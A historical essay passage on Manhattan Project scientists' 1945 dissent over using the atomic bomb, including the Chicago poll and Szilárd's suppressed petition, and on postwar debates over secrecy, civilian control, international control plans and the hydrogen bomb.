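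Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, suspects that Compton meant to weaken the report's effect, and considers both of Compton's complaints mistaken. The Franck Report had discussed saving American lives and argued that the loss of trust might outweigh this. The demonstration it proposed was also meant to show the world what the bomb could do. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, because they could write to Washington or go there but never got a reaction.

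Another group, fifteen project scientists named on a letter of 6 June in Szilárd's papers at the UC San Diego Library, had tried to change who gave the advice. They asked for a chemist on the Scientific Panel and proposed Harold Urey, but the panel's membership did not change. Their reasons were purely professional, though Urey had just been to see Byrnes with Szilárd and would have brought a critic's view to the panel.

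The panel replied on 16 June with a two-page report signed by Oppenheimer, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel first advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they could cooperate on it. It acknowledged that scientists disagreed about using the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others wanted to save American lives, and thought that military use would also improve the chances of preventing future wars. The panel sided with the second group because it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

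The four physicists then added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. Franck and his colleagues had admitted much the same five days earlier, and for that reason asked the country's political leaders to weigh the question. The panel, by contrast, had just given political and military advice. Whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender depended on the Japanese government, which none of the four had studied professionally. They also never answered the argument that a pessimist should want delay.

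The Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June and reaffirmed its own advice of 1 June. Teaching American History's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* quotes wording that defines the target slightly more broadly than before, as a military installation or war plant next to "homes or other buildings most susceptible to damage". According to OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, the committee also thought Truman should mention a new weapon to the Soviet Union at the coming Potsdam summit. This was much less than the consultation the panel had proposed.

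### Bard's dissent

Bard (1945), a member of the Interim Committee, changed his mind and wrote on 27 June, in *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy*, that Japan should have two or three days' warning. He cited America's reputation for humanity and fair play, and his strong feeling that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that after Potsdam, American envoys could meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China to explain Russia's position, give some information about the bomb and pass on whatever assurances the President wished to offer about the Emperor.

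Bard thought nobody in the country could reliably predict whether this would work, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out". He was more careful than the panel, which treated the lack of a promising demonstration as a reason not to attempt one.

Bard left his post on 1 July. According to the historian Alice Kimball Smith's 1958 account, he met Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered invasion carefully. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that the British government consented on 4 July to the use of the bomb against Japan.

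### 150 votes in Chicago

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who by then directed the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels (1945) reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* that he took a written list of five options to eight section chiefs, who showed it to some members of their groups one at a time. Each person put the number of the option closest to their own view in an envelope. Daniels left out the patent staff and the Argonne Laboratory, a separate site near Chicago, and estimated that two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

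| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
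| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The published transcript of Daniels's memorandum dates the poll to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Ptak (2008) places the poll before the bomb test of 16 July, which fits Thursday 12 July, so the "18" is probably a misreading or typing error for "12". If so, the voters could not have known whether the bomb would work.

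People have used these figures to support opposite conclusions. The first three options allowed full military use of the bomb if Japan still refused to surrender, and together they received 131 of the 150 votes, or 87 per cent. But options 2, 3 and 4 all included a demonstration, and together they received 124 votes, or 83 per cent. Adding the three people who wanted secrecy and no use raises the second figure to 85 per cent. The two majorities overlap because 108 people voted for options 2 and 3, which called for a demonstration first and accepted an attack if it failed.

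The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the least clear. It could have meant an explosion over an empty stretch of coast, an attack on an isolated naval base, or the destruction of one city followed by a pause. The contrast with "full use" suggests something less than an ordinary attack, but Daniels's memorandum does not define the phrase.

Kenneth Nichols, the colonel who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, interpreted the poll in the way that suited the Army. He wrote to Groves on 25 July that the poll and the scientists' other papers generally supported the existing plans. In his 1987 book he added the votes for options 1 and 2 and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". In 1960 *U.S. News & World Report* had instead combined options 2 and 3 and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration.

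The magazine's reading is closer to the poll's wording. Whatever the 69 voters had in mind, they chose an option that gave Japan a new chance to surrender after the first explosion. The Army's plans included no such chance, and it dropped the second bomb three days after the first. Still, this was a quick secret vote on options that other people had written, and nobody asked the voters how they thought Japan would respond.

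### The petition, before and after revision

Szilárd was already collecting signatures when Daniels held his poll. When the Army suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, he guessed that a test was close. By then he had given up hope of stopping the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted the scientists to go on record against it.

Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, told colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that it would matter that a large number of scientists had opposed the bomb's use on moral grounds, however small their chance of influencing events. He wrote that many scientists blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, even though those Germans would have risked death or prison, while American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. The public could not protest because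 it did not know that the bomb existed.

Szilárd deliberately left strategy out of the petition. He had drafted a separate letter to the Secretary of War in which he argued that an attack would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. He took no position on the timing of a demonstration, since an early one and a late one each had advantages in dealing with the Soviet Union.

The first version of the petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 3 July. Szilárd called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". He also condemned the Air Force's existing campaign in Japan, writing that it used methods the American public had denounced a few years earlier when Germany bombed English cities. He asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks "in the present phase of the war". He acknowledged that the United States might have to re-examine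 its position if Japan rejected publicly announced terms. The draft attracted 59 signatures in Chicago, but some colleagues objected to the wording, and he never submitted it.

Szilárd softened the text to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he dropped the passages on ruthlessness and the comparison with Germany. He conceded that if Japan refused to surrender, the United States might "in certain circumstances, find itself forced to resort to" atomic bombs. He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself before deciding. Szilárd also added a passage on the danger of rival powers possessing such weapons without any control. He argued that the United States had an obligation of restraint because it was ahead.

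Seventy people at the Met Lab signed this version, eleven more than had signed the draft. Some counts are as low as 67, probably because the signatures were spread over several identical sheets. The signers included Wigner and Walter Bartky, an assistant director, but twenty were research assistants or junior scientists, and a dozen worked in biology or health. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilárd and J. J. Nickson, a doctor, signed the petition. Franck, Seaborg and Rabinowitch were among those who did not.

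### How the petition reached a secret file

Edward Teller received a copy of the petition at Los Alamos and consulted Oppenheimer. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller's later recollection that Oppenheimer told him scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind". Teller did not circulate the petition, and said he was ashamed that he had let Oppenheimer talk him out of it. But the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that the two men had never disagreed about the matter.

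If Teller remembered correctly, Oppenheimer applied his rule selectively. A month earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's advice in favour of military use, so in practice the rule restricted only scientists who had not been officially asked for political advice.

The petition did better at Oak Ridge, where Wigner took a copy. Howard Gest, later a microbiologist, signed there as a young chemist and went through the government's file after he retired. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted 67 signatures on an Oak Ridge text that differed from Szilárd's. Its signers wanted the United States to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction, and to give Japan time to consider the consequences of fighting on. They thought this would also make the bomb more effective in the war. Another petition, dated 13 July, had 18 signatures.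 Altogether, about 150 people signed at least one of the petitions.

The Army stopped the signing at Oak Ridge, saying the petition revealed that a usable bomb was nearly ready. The security concern was legitimate, but it meant the scientists could not discuss the bomb's use in writing until it was too late to affect it.

Colleagues persuaded Szilárd to send the petition through official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton in an envelope addressed to the President, and asked that only someone authorised to open the President's mail open it. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Nichols recommended forwarding the papers to Truman "with the proper comments", because he thought this would help keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels. Groves held the papers for a week, and his office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August. Stimson's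 assistant, George Harrison, put them in a secret file. Gest examined the envelope decades later and found that somebody had torn it open roughly.

By Gest's own chronology, Stimson had returned from Europe on 30 July and only Truman was away, although many accounts give Stimson's absence as a reason the petition was not sent on. In a May 1946 note for the files, an Army captain, Gordon Arneson, gave the further reasons that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had an adequate opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel. But officials had chosen the panel, and it had rejected the view most of the petitioners held.

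Soon after the bombings, Szilárd tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret. An officer wrote to Szilárd in a letter stamped "Secret". The officer said he could only guess at Groves's reasons, but that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project before the war ended. The government kept the petition secret until 1958, although it contained no technical information. Szilárd made fun of the episode in a story about his own trial as a war criminal. He offers the petition in his defence, and the prosecutor replies that he should have known better than to give it to the head of the project.

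The Army kept files on the signers too. Gene Dannen, an independent researcher who transcribed the petition, found two undated lists in the same archive folder, probably from late 1945 and late 1946. They sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often gave the date a person had left the project. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. This is plausible, but neither list gives a purpose. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few signers continued in weapons work. Some could not get a security clearance, and others did not want to continue. Groves certainly wanted to punish Szilárd. He wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask whether Szilárd had given the British secret information, but never found anything he could use.

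### Why the dissent came from Chicago

The usual explanation for the dissent at the Met Lab is that its scientists, unlike those at Los Alamos, had little urgent work left. To object, they also had to know what the project was making. Because of compartmentalisation, few people at the production plants could have understood the petition, let alone signed it. The Oak Ridge signers worked instead at Clinton Laboratories, a research site with a reactor and a pilot plant for plutonium. Some had moved there from Chicago, including Gest's group in 1943. Like their former colleagues at the Met Lab, they knew about the bomb but were not assembling it.

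But nobody held a poll at Los Alamos, and Teller never circulated the petition there, so the lack of signatures is weak evidence of what scientists there thought. The chemist Lilli Hornig remembered hearing about the petition and thinking it a good idea, though she assumed the military had already decided. Much depended on a few individuals. Szilárd and Franck were at Chicago, while the most respected man at Los Alamos supported military use.

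The division of labour also weakened the protest. The Chicago scientists could have stopped work in July 1945 without delaying either bomb. The people who could have delayed the bombs were at Los Alamos, where they had the least time to think about it and the least contact with critics.

### Could an earlier or public appeal have changed anything?

Szilárd lost time by revising the petition. If he had sent the 3 July draft to the White House immediately, it might have arrived before Truman left for Potsdam on 7 July, and well before the Army finalised its orders on 25 July. Instead, he waited two weeks, gained eleven more signatures and gave the petition to the officials who had the strongest reasons to delay it.

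Speed might not have helped. Bard had been on the Interim Committee and spoke to Truman in person, without result. In papers dated 2 and 16 July, Stimson himself urged Truman to warn Japan (State Department, 1945). On 26 July Truman issued a public ultimatum, the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms of surrender and promised that Japanese soldiers could return to peaceful lives. The Japanese government did not accept it. Truman could have claimed that this met the petition's first condition, but Szilárd could have replied that the terms were not detailed enough, since they did not settle the Emperor's future, and that nobody had told Japan about the bomb.

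The historian Barton Bernstein thinks that by 1945 the project's momentum was too great for a petition to stop it, and Gest, who signed one, agrees. Groves described Truman's part in similar terms, calling it "a decision not to upset the existing plans", according to the Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*. Other writers, including the physicist P. M. S. Blackett and the historian Gar Alperovitz, argue that the United States used the bomb largely to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. If they are right, warnings about Soviet distrust were unlikely to persuade officials who wanted to impress Moscow.

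Wellerstein's 2025 book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, makes the scientists' failure more significant. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises the book's argument that Truman hardly made a decision at all. He inherited a project that ran without him and let his subordinates continue it. His one real intervention was to support Stimson in sparing Kyoto. Wellerstein thinks he misunderstood even that, because Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima and left Truman believing that the target was a military base rather than a city.

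The main evidence is Truman's journal for 25 July. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* adds that a sample announcement given to Truman named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base". It also says that Stimson's notes of his briefings never mention telling the President that civilians would die. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids".

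If Truman was mistaken, a petition could have told him something he did not know, but the draft of 3 July would have done this better than the final version. The draft wrote plainly about destroying Japanese cities. To make the text more acceptable to his colleagues, Szilárd removed this fact, which may have been the one Truman most needed to hear. The final version referred only to "attacks on Japan", and mentioned cities when describing future dangers.

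Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the journal differently. Truman may have been comforting himself or writing for later readers. In April Stimson had described the bomb to him as the most terrible weapon in history, though when Groves gave him a 23-page report at the same 45-minute meeting, Truman complained that he did not like reading papers. Even if Wellerstein is right, Truman expected to use the bomb. Better information might have led him to ask for a different target or to insist on approving a second attack, but there is little sign that he would have decided against using it. He later told an aide, Clark Clifford, that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough.

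There was time to try a demonstration. The invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, as Byers points out, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that Japan would probably have surrendered by then even without the atomic bomb, an invasion or Soviet entry into the war. Historians still dispute that judgement. But a demonstration would have used one of very few bombs. On 24 July Truman saw a forecast that one plutonium bomb would be ready around 6 August, another around 24 August and perhaps three in September. The untested uranium bomb would also be ready in early August. Fighting and conventional bombing would have continued while officials waited for Japan to respond. Szilárd said in 1960 that a demonstration was not the real issue, because threatening violence to end a war was as immoral as using it. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

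A public appeal was the only way around Groves, and nobody attempted one. AI employees can publish an open letter about a product everybody has heard of, but in July 1945 a scientist could not publicly oppose the bomb without revealing that it existed. Doing so would have broken the Espionage Act and alerted Japan, and by the Franck Report's reasoning it might have started the arms race. Officials could also have used the breach to discredit every other critic in the project. The Army continued to threaten scientists with the Espionage Act after Japan stopped fighting, in a letter from Nichols to Szilárd.

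Some of them spoke out anyway. In early September, Samuel Allison, a physicist who had helped direct the New Mexico test, was the spokesman for seventeen atomic scientists horrified by the bombings. According to *Scientists Horrified*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past, Allison had hoped that the United States could end the war by dropping a bomb on an uninhabited island or into the sea off Japan.

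## 1945 to 1963: what scientists won and lost in public life

Allison and his colleagues could criticise the bombings in September 1945 because everyone now knew the bomb existed. The end of the war also let scientists go back to their universities, where they depended less on the Army's goodwill. They still had to know what they could legally say. Groves had commissioned the Smyth Report to settle this, and it was already out.

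Groves wanted the Smyth Report partly to justify the project's cost, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the period written with later technologies such as AI in mind. Henry Smyth hoped scientists would use the report to inform other citizens. In his closing chapter, *General Summary*, he wrote that military security had kept Congress and the public from debating the bomb, and that it raised "political and social questions" the people should decide through their representatives. With the report published, a physicist could explain in a public lecture how the plants worked and why other countries would soon build their own. Other facts, such as the number of American bombs, remained secret.

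Some of the strongest opponents of secrecy attacked the report for telling the Soviets too much. They included Szilárd, Henry Wallace and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity agency. Zaidi and Dafoe think these critics wanted to discredit the Army's management to help the case for civilian control. Nine young physicists prepared a manuscript arguing that scientific secrecy was futile. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the manuscript became a test of how freely people could discuss the bomb.

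### Two bills in Congress

In the last weeks of the war, Army lawyers drafted a bill for the postwar programme with help from Bush and Conant, and on 3 October Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. The May–Johnson bill, named after Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over atomic research and materials. Serving military officers could have held its senior posts, and the commission would have made its own secrecy rules, much as the Army and Navy did.

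Gosling writes that Groves, Bush and Conant told the House that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge opposed it, dividing the profession much as the petitions had that summer. According to Time magazine, the critics thought the bill's emphasis on secrecy reflected an Army view of the atom as mainly a weapon. The critics included Urey and Herbert Anderson, who had withheld his doctoral thesis at Szilárd's request in 1940.

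The scientists no longer had to send their views through Groves. In November 1945, associations of scientists from the project's main sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. According to the historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, some thirty scientists went to Washington between October and December. They gave interviews, wrote articles, spoke on the radio and met politicians, gaining influence "in excess of their numbers". In December, Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago to warn the public about the bomb.

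The scientists also needed allies in Congress, and the most important was Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut. According to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), McMahon saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue. He chaired a special Senate committee and made Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos over compartmentalisation, its scientific adviser. James Newman, a government lawyer, helped to write an alternative to the May–Johnson bill. By the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support for May–Johnson. The scientists, who had had no comparable influence during the war, had helped to defeat a bill backed by the President, the Army and their own most famous colleagues.

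McMahon's bill, introduced on 20 December, proposed a full-time civilian commission. Wellerstein says the bill originally had no secrecy rules, while Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, writes that it would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to separate the two. For example, the rate at which carbon absorbs neutrons is a basic fact of physics, but an engineer can also use it to determine whether a graphite reactor will work.

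### The Gouzenko affair and Restricted Data

Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with documents about Soviet spying in Canada. The story reached the press in February 1946, while the Senate was still holding hearings on McMahon's bill. Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked it. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have, but say the source could also have been in the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves was not very worried about the spies, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the news helped those who wanted tighter secrecy and a larger role for the military.

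In April 1946, McMahon's committee amended the bill to add a Military Liaison Committee, which Senator Arthur Vandenberg had pressed for, and a new legal category called Restricted Data. The House then required the FBI to investigate everyone with access to such data, and made death or life imprisonment the maximum penalty for giving it away. Truman signed the law on 1 August.

The scientists hardly resisted these changes. Wellerstein says their movement had lost momentum by then, and its members just wanted a law that did not put the military in charge. Quist suggests that wartime experience also played a part, because so many academic scientists had worked under strict secrecy that peacetime controls seemed less strange than they would have in 1939.

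The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing bomb material or using it to generate power. The only exceptions were data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen produces it without government help, whereas ordinary government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Officials therefore call Restricted Data "born classified".

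Scientists had campaigned against the May–Johnson bill partly because of its secrecy provisions, but the law they got was stricter on secrecy. Wellerstein calls it "much worse than May-Johnson", which would have handled atomic secrets in the usual military way. The courts have never settled how much information the born-classified category covers. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used only public information. A later report to the U.S. Congress notes that the judge did not directly address the idea of born-classified information. He doubted that the article was a "do-it-yourself" guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

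Civilian control was real but incomplete. The President appointed five commissioners, with the Senate's approval, and they could hold no other job. The Commission owned all bomb material and nearly all the plants that made it, and it could make weapons only with the President's consent, renewed at least once a year. But the head of its weapons division had to be a military officer. The Military Liaison Committee could object to any decision on military matters, and if the Secretary of War or of the Navy agreed, he could appeal to the President. The President could also hand bombs over to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that from the Eisenhower administration onward the military held nearly every weapon in the stockpile but still needed presidential authority to use them.

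The Act also cut off America's wartime partners. It forbade exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Roosevelt had secretly promised Churchill that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. Most policymakers did not know about the promise, which helped Congress to break it, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that Truman ignored it when he found out.

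### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

Scientists had more influence over the first detailed plan for international control. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and in January Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department, to work out an American position. The committee turned to a board of five consultants, made up of Lilienthal as chair, three people from industry, and Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and did most of the drafting. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that nobody could have drawn up the plan without a scientist.

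In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed to take all work on making bomb material away from national governments. The consultants thought it unrealistic to rely on a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb. They also rejected a system based on inspection, because if countries could lawfully run plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with it. Under the proposal, a secret separation plant would break the agreement simply by existing, whatever its owner said it was for.

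A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would carry this out in stages:

1. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, and own or lease every useful deposit.
2. It would take over the plants that made bomb material, including Oak Ridge and Hanford, and do its own research, even on weapons.
3. It would supply fuel to national power stations and laboratories, which it would license and inspect.
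4. It would spread its own plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized them, no country would have a great advantage.

The third stage depended on "denaturing", or mixing the fuel with another isotope that would spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. The Franck Report had suggested something similar. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could, with great effort, remove the added isotope, but they still expected too much of the method. Groves and several scientists criticised it soon after the plan came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe say that history has not supported the idea.

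The consultants also left unclear whether the United States would destroy its bombs or give them to the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because the plan's supporters disagreed. The plan set no penalties either. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on openness and shared security measures, so it could work only if the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated.

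The board submitted the report in secret, but it soon leaked, and the State Department then published it. Truman and Byrnes were unenthusiastic about it, but people took it for official American policy.

### What Baruch changed and why Stalin refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. He presented his own version on 14 June 1946, and five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with a different proposal.

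| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority controls all mines and dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up in stages; their fate is unclear | The United States gives them up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
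| Violations | No set penalties | Certain punishment, which no country can veto | Each country punishes its own offenders; the veto remains |

OSTI regards enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe think his proposal to begin with a survey of Soviet resources mattered just as much. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States, having given up very little, could have learned what the Soviets had and then abandoned the plan. Wallace made the same criticism at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

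Baruch cared most about the veto, which each permanent member of the UN Security Council could use to block action. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto mattered little in practice. If a great power broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could respond only by threatening war, which they could do without the Security Council's permission. Oppenheimer resented the changes too. Wellerstein is kinder to Baruch. He points out that violations and inspections have caused trouble in every arms control agreement since, so Baruch had at least found the right problem.

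The Soviet government had more basic objections. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, says the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the plan that October as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Americans replied that the Soviet proposals contained no international control. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, had already warned his superiors that this made their position look weak. In November Stalin approved a new point calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. So a scientist may have had some influence on the Soviet side too, but only on how his government argued its case. Stalin's bomb programme was already well under way, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

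The United States made its offer harder to believe in July 1946, when negotiations had barely begun, by exploding two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effects on ships. It invited Soviet observers to watch. The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

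### Secrecy, trust and whether any plan could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damaged American policy by concentrating power in whoever controlled the information. Groves could win an argument by saying his opponents did not know the facts. His forecast that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away rested mainly on an effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he kept to himself because it was secret. Bush, Conant and Szilárd disagreed with the forecast, but secrecy rules kept them from properly challenging him. Truman came to believe in a long American monopoly, which made an agreement seem less urgent.

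Even the military was badly informed. In January 1946 its planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves. The United States had only about seven at the end of that year, and Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. The public was poorly informed too. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. Scientists kept explaining that there was no single secret, but they seem to have persuaded few people.

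Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to reach an agreement "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to prevent one, and they do not claim that openness would have saved international control. The hardest cause to overcome was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed Soviet military weaknesses. Stalin was also unwilling to let foreign inspectors roam the country, and many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the much larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 or if the two countries had been roughly equal in both nuclear and conventional forces.

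Other writers put more weight on the plan's terms. In a 2025 study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will never regard such an offer as fair. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses that Stalin, who was close to having his own bomb, would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. These explanations are compatible. A fairer first stage might have made a Soviet refusal more embarrassing, but there is no sign that Stalin would have stopped his programme in return. The case that secrecy did harm is strongest in the United States, where it kept officials from seeing how little time they had.

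The scientists also made mistakes. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, the scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on civilian control than on examining the American plan for international control. Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. The diplomat George Kennan, who met some of them that summer, thought them as politically innocent as "six-year-old maidens". By mid-1947 Oppenheimer had lost hope, and he asked Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

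### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer could still advise the government officially, as chairman of the General Advisory Committee. The 1946 Act had created this committee of nine civilians, appointed by the President, to advise the Atomic Energy Commission on "scientific and technical matters". Conant, Fermi, Rabi and Seaborg were also members.

The Soviet test of August 1949 led the Commission to ask the committee about a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission bomb to make light nuclei fuse. Engineers could in principle make such a weapon as powerful as they liked. When the committee met at the end of October, Seaborg was abroad, and the other eight members all advised against the programme. Their technical reasons were that nobody had a working design and that the new bomb would need reactors that could otherwise make plutonium. Their case did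 not rest on the bomb being impossible, since they put the chance of success within five years at better than even.

They objected mainly to the weapon itself. They thought it would be useful only against very large targets, which meant cities, and that ordinary atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet attack. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it and warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted Washington to invite other countries to join it in promising not to develop the bomb. Baruch's plan had failed partly over inspection. Fermi and Rabi argued that their proposed promise needed no inspectors, because a country would have to test such a weapon and others could probably detect the test from a distance.

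In 1945, Oppenheimer and Fermi sat on a panel that disclaimed any special competence in politics. In 1949, they gave political and moral advice to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had asked mainly about a weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The Commission also opposed the hydrogen bomb programme, by three votes to two, with Henry Smyth, by then a commissioner, in the majority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lawrence and Teller supported it, as did Senator McMahon, whom the scientists had helped in 1946.

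The public could not follow the argument because the advice was secret. Most Americans first heard of the proposed bomb in November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson, co-sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, let it slip on television while complaining that scientists talked too much. On 31 January 1950, Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense for about seven minutes. According to one official, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s.

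American restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviet Union. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. Fermi and Rabi might have replied that under their proposal the United States could at least have detected a Soviet test and then started its own programme. Nobody put the idea to Moscow. In 1952 Bush tried to persuade Acheson, by then Secretary of State, to postpone the first American fusion test and seek an agreement on testing, but the government went ahead.

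Scientists outside the committee could object in public once Truman had announced the decision, but the rules on Restricted Data limited what they could say. In February 1950 Bethe and eleven other physicists urged the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. When Bethe wrote about the weapon for *Scientific American* that spring, the Commission made the magazine cut technical passages and destroy 3,000 printed copies, though the editor protested that the information was already public. Bethe later worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer's committee also came to support it in 1951, after Teller and the mathematician Stanisław Ulam found a promising design.

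### The hearing that removed Oppenheimer's clearance

In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to keep Oppenheimer away from secret information during an investigation. In December Lewis Strauss, a supporter of the hydrogen bomb who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer that the Commission had suspended his clearance. The letter of charges came from Kenneth Nichols, the former colonel who had passed Szilárd's petition to Groves in 1945 and was now the Commission's general manager. Most of the charges concerned communist friends and relatives, whom the Army had known about when Groves cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, but the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

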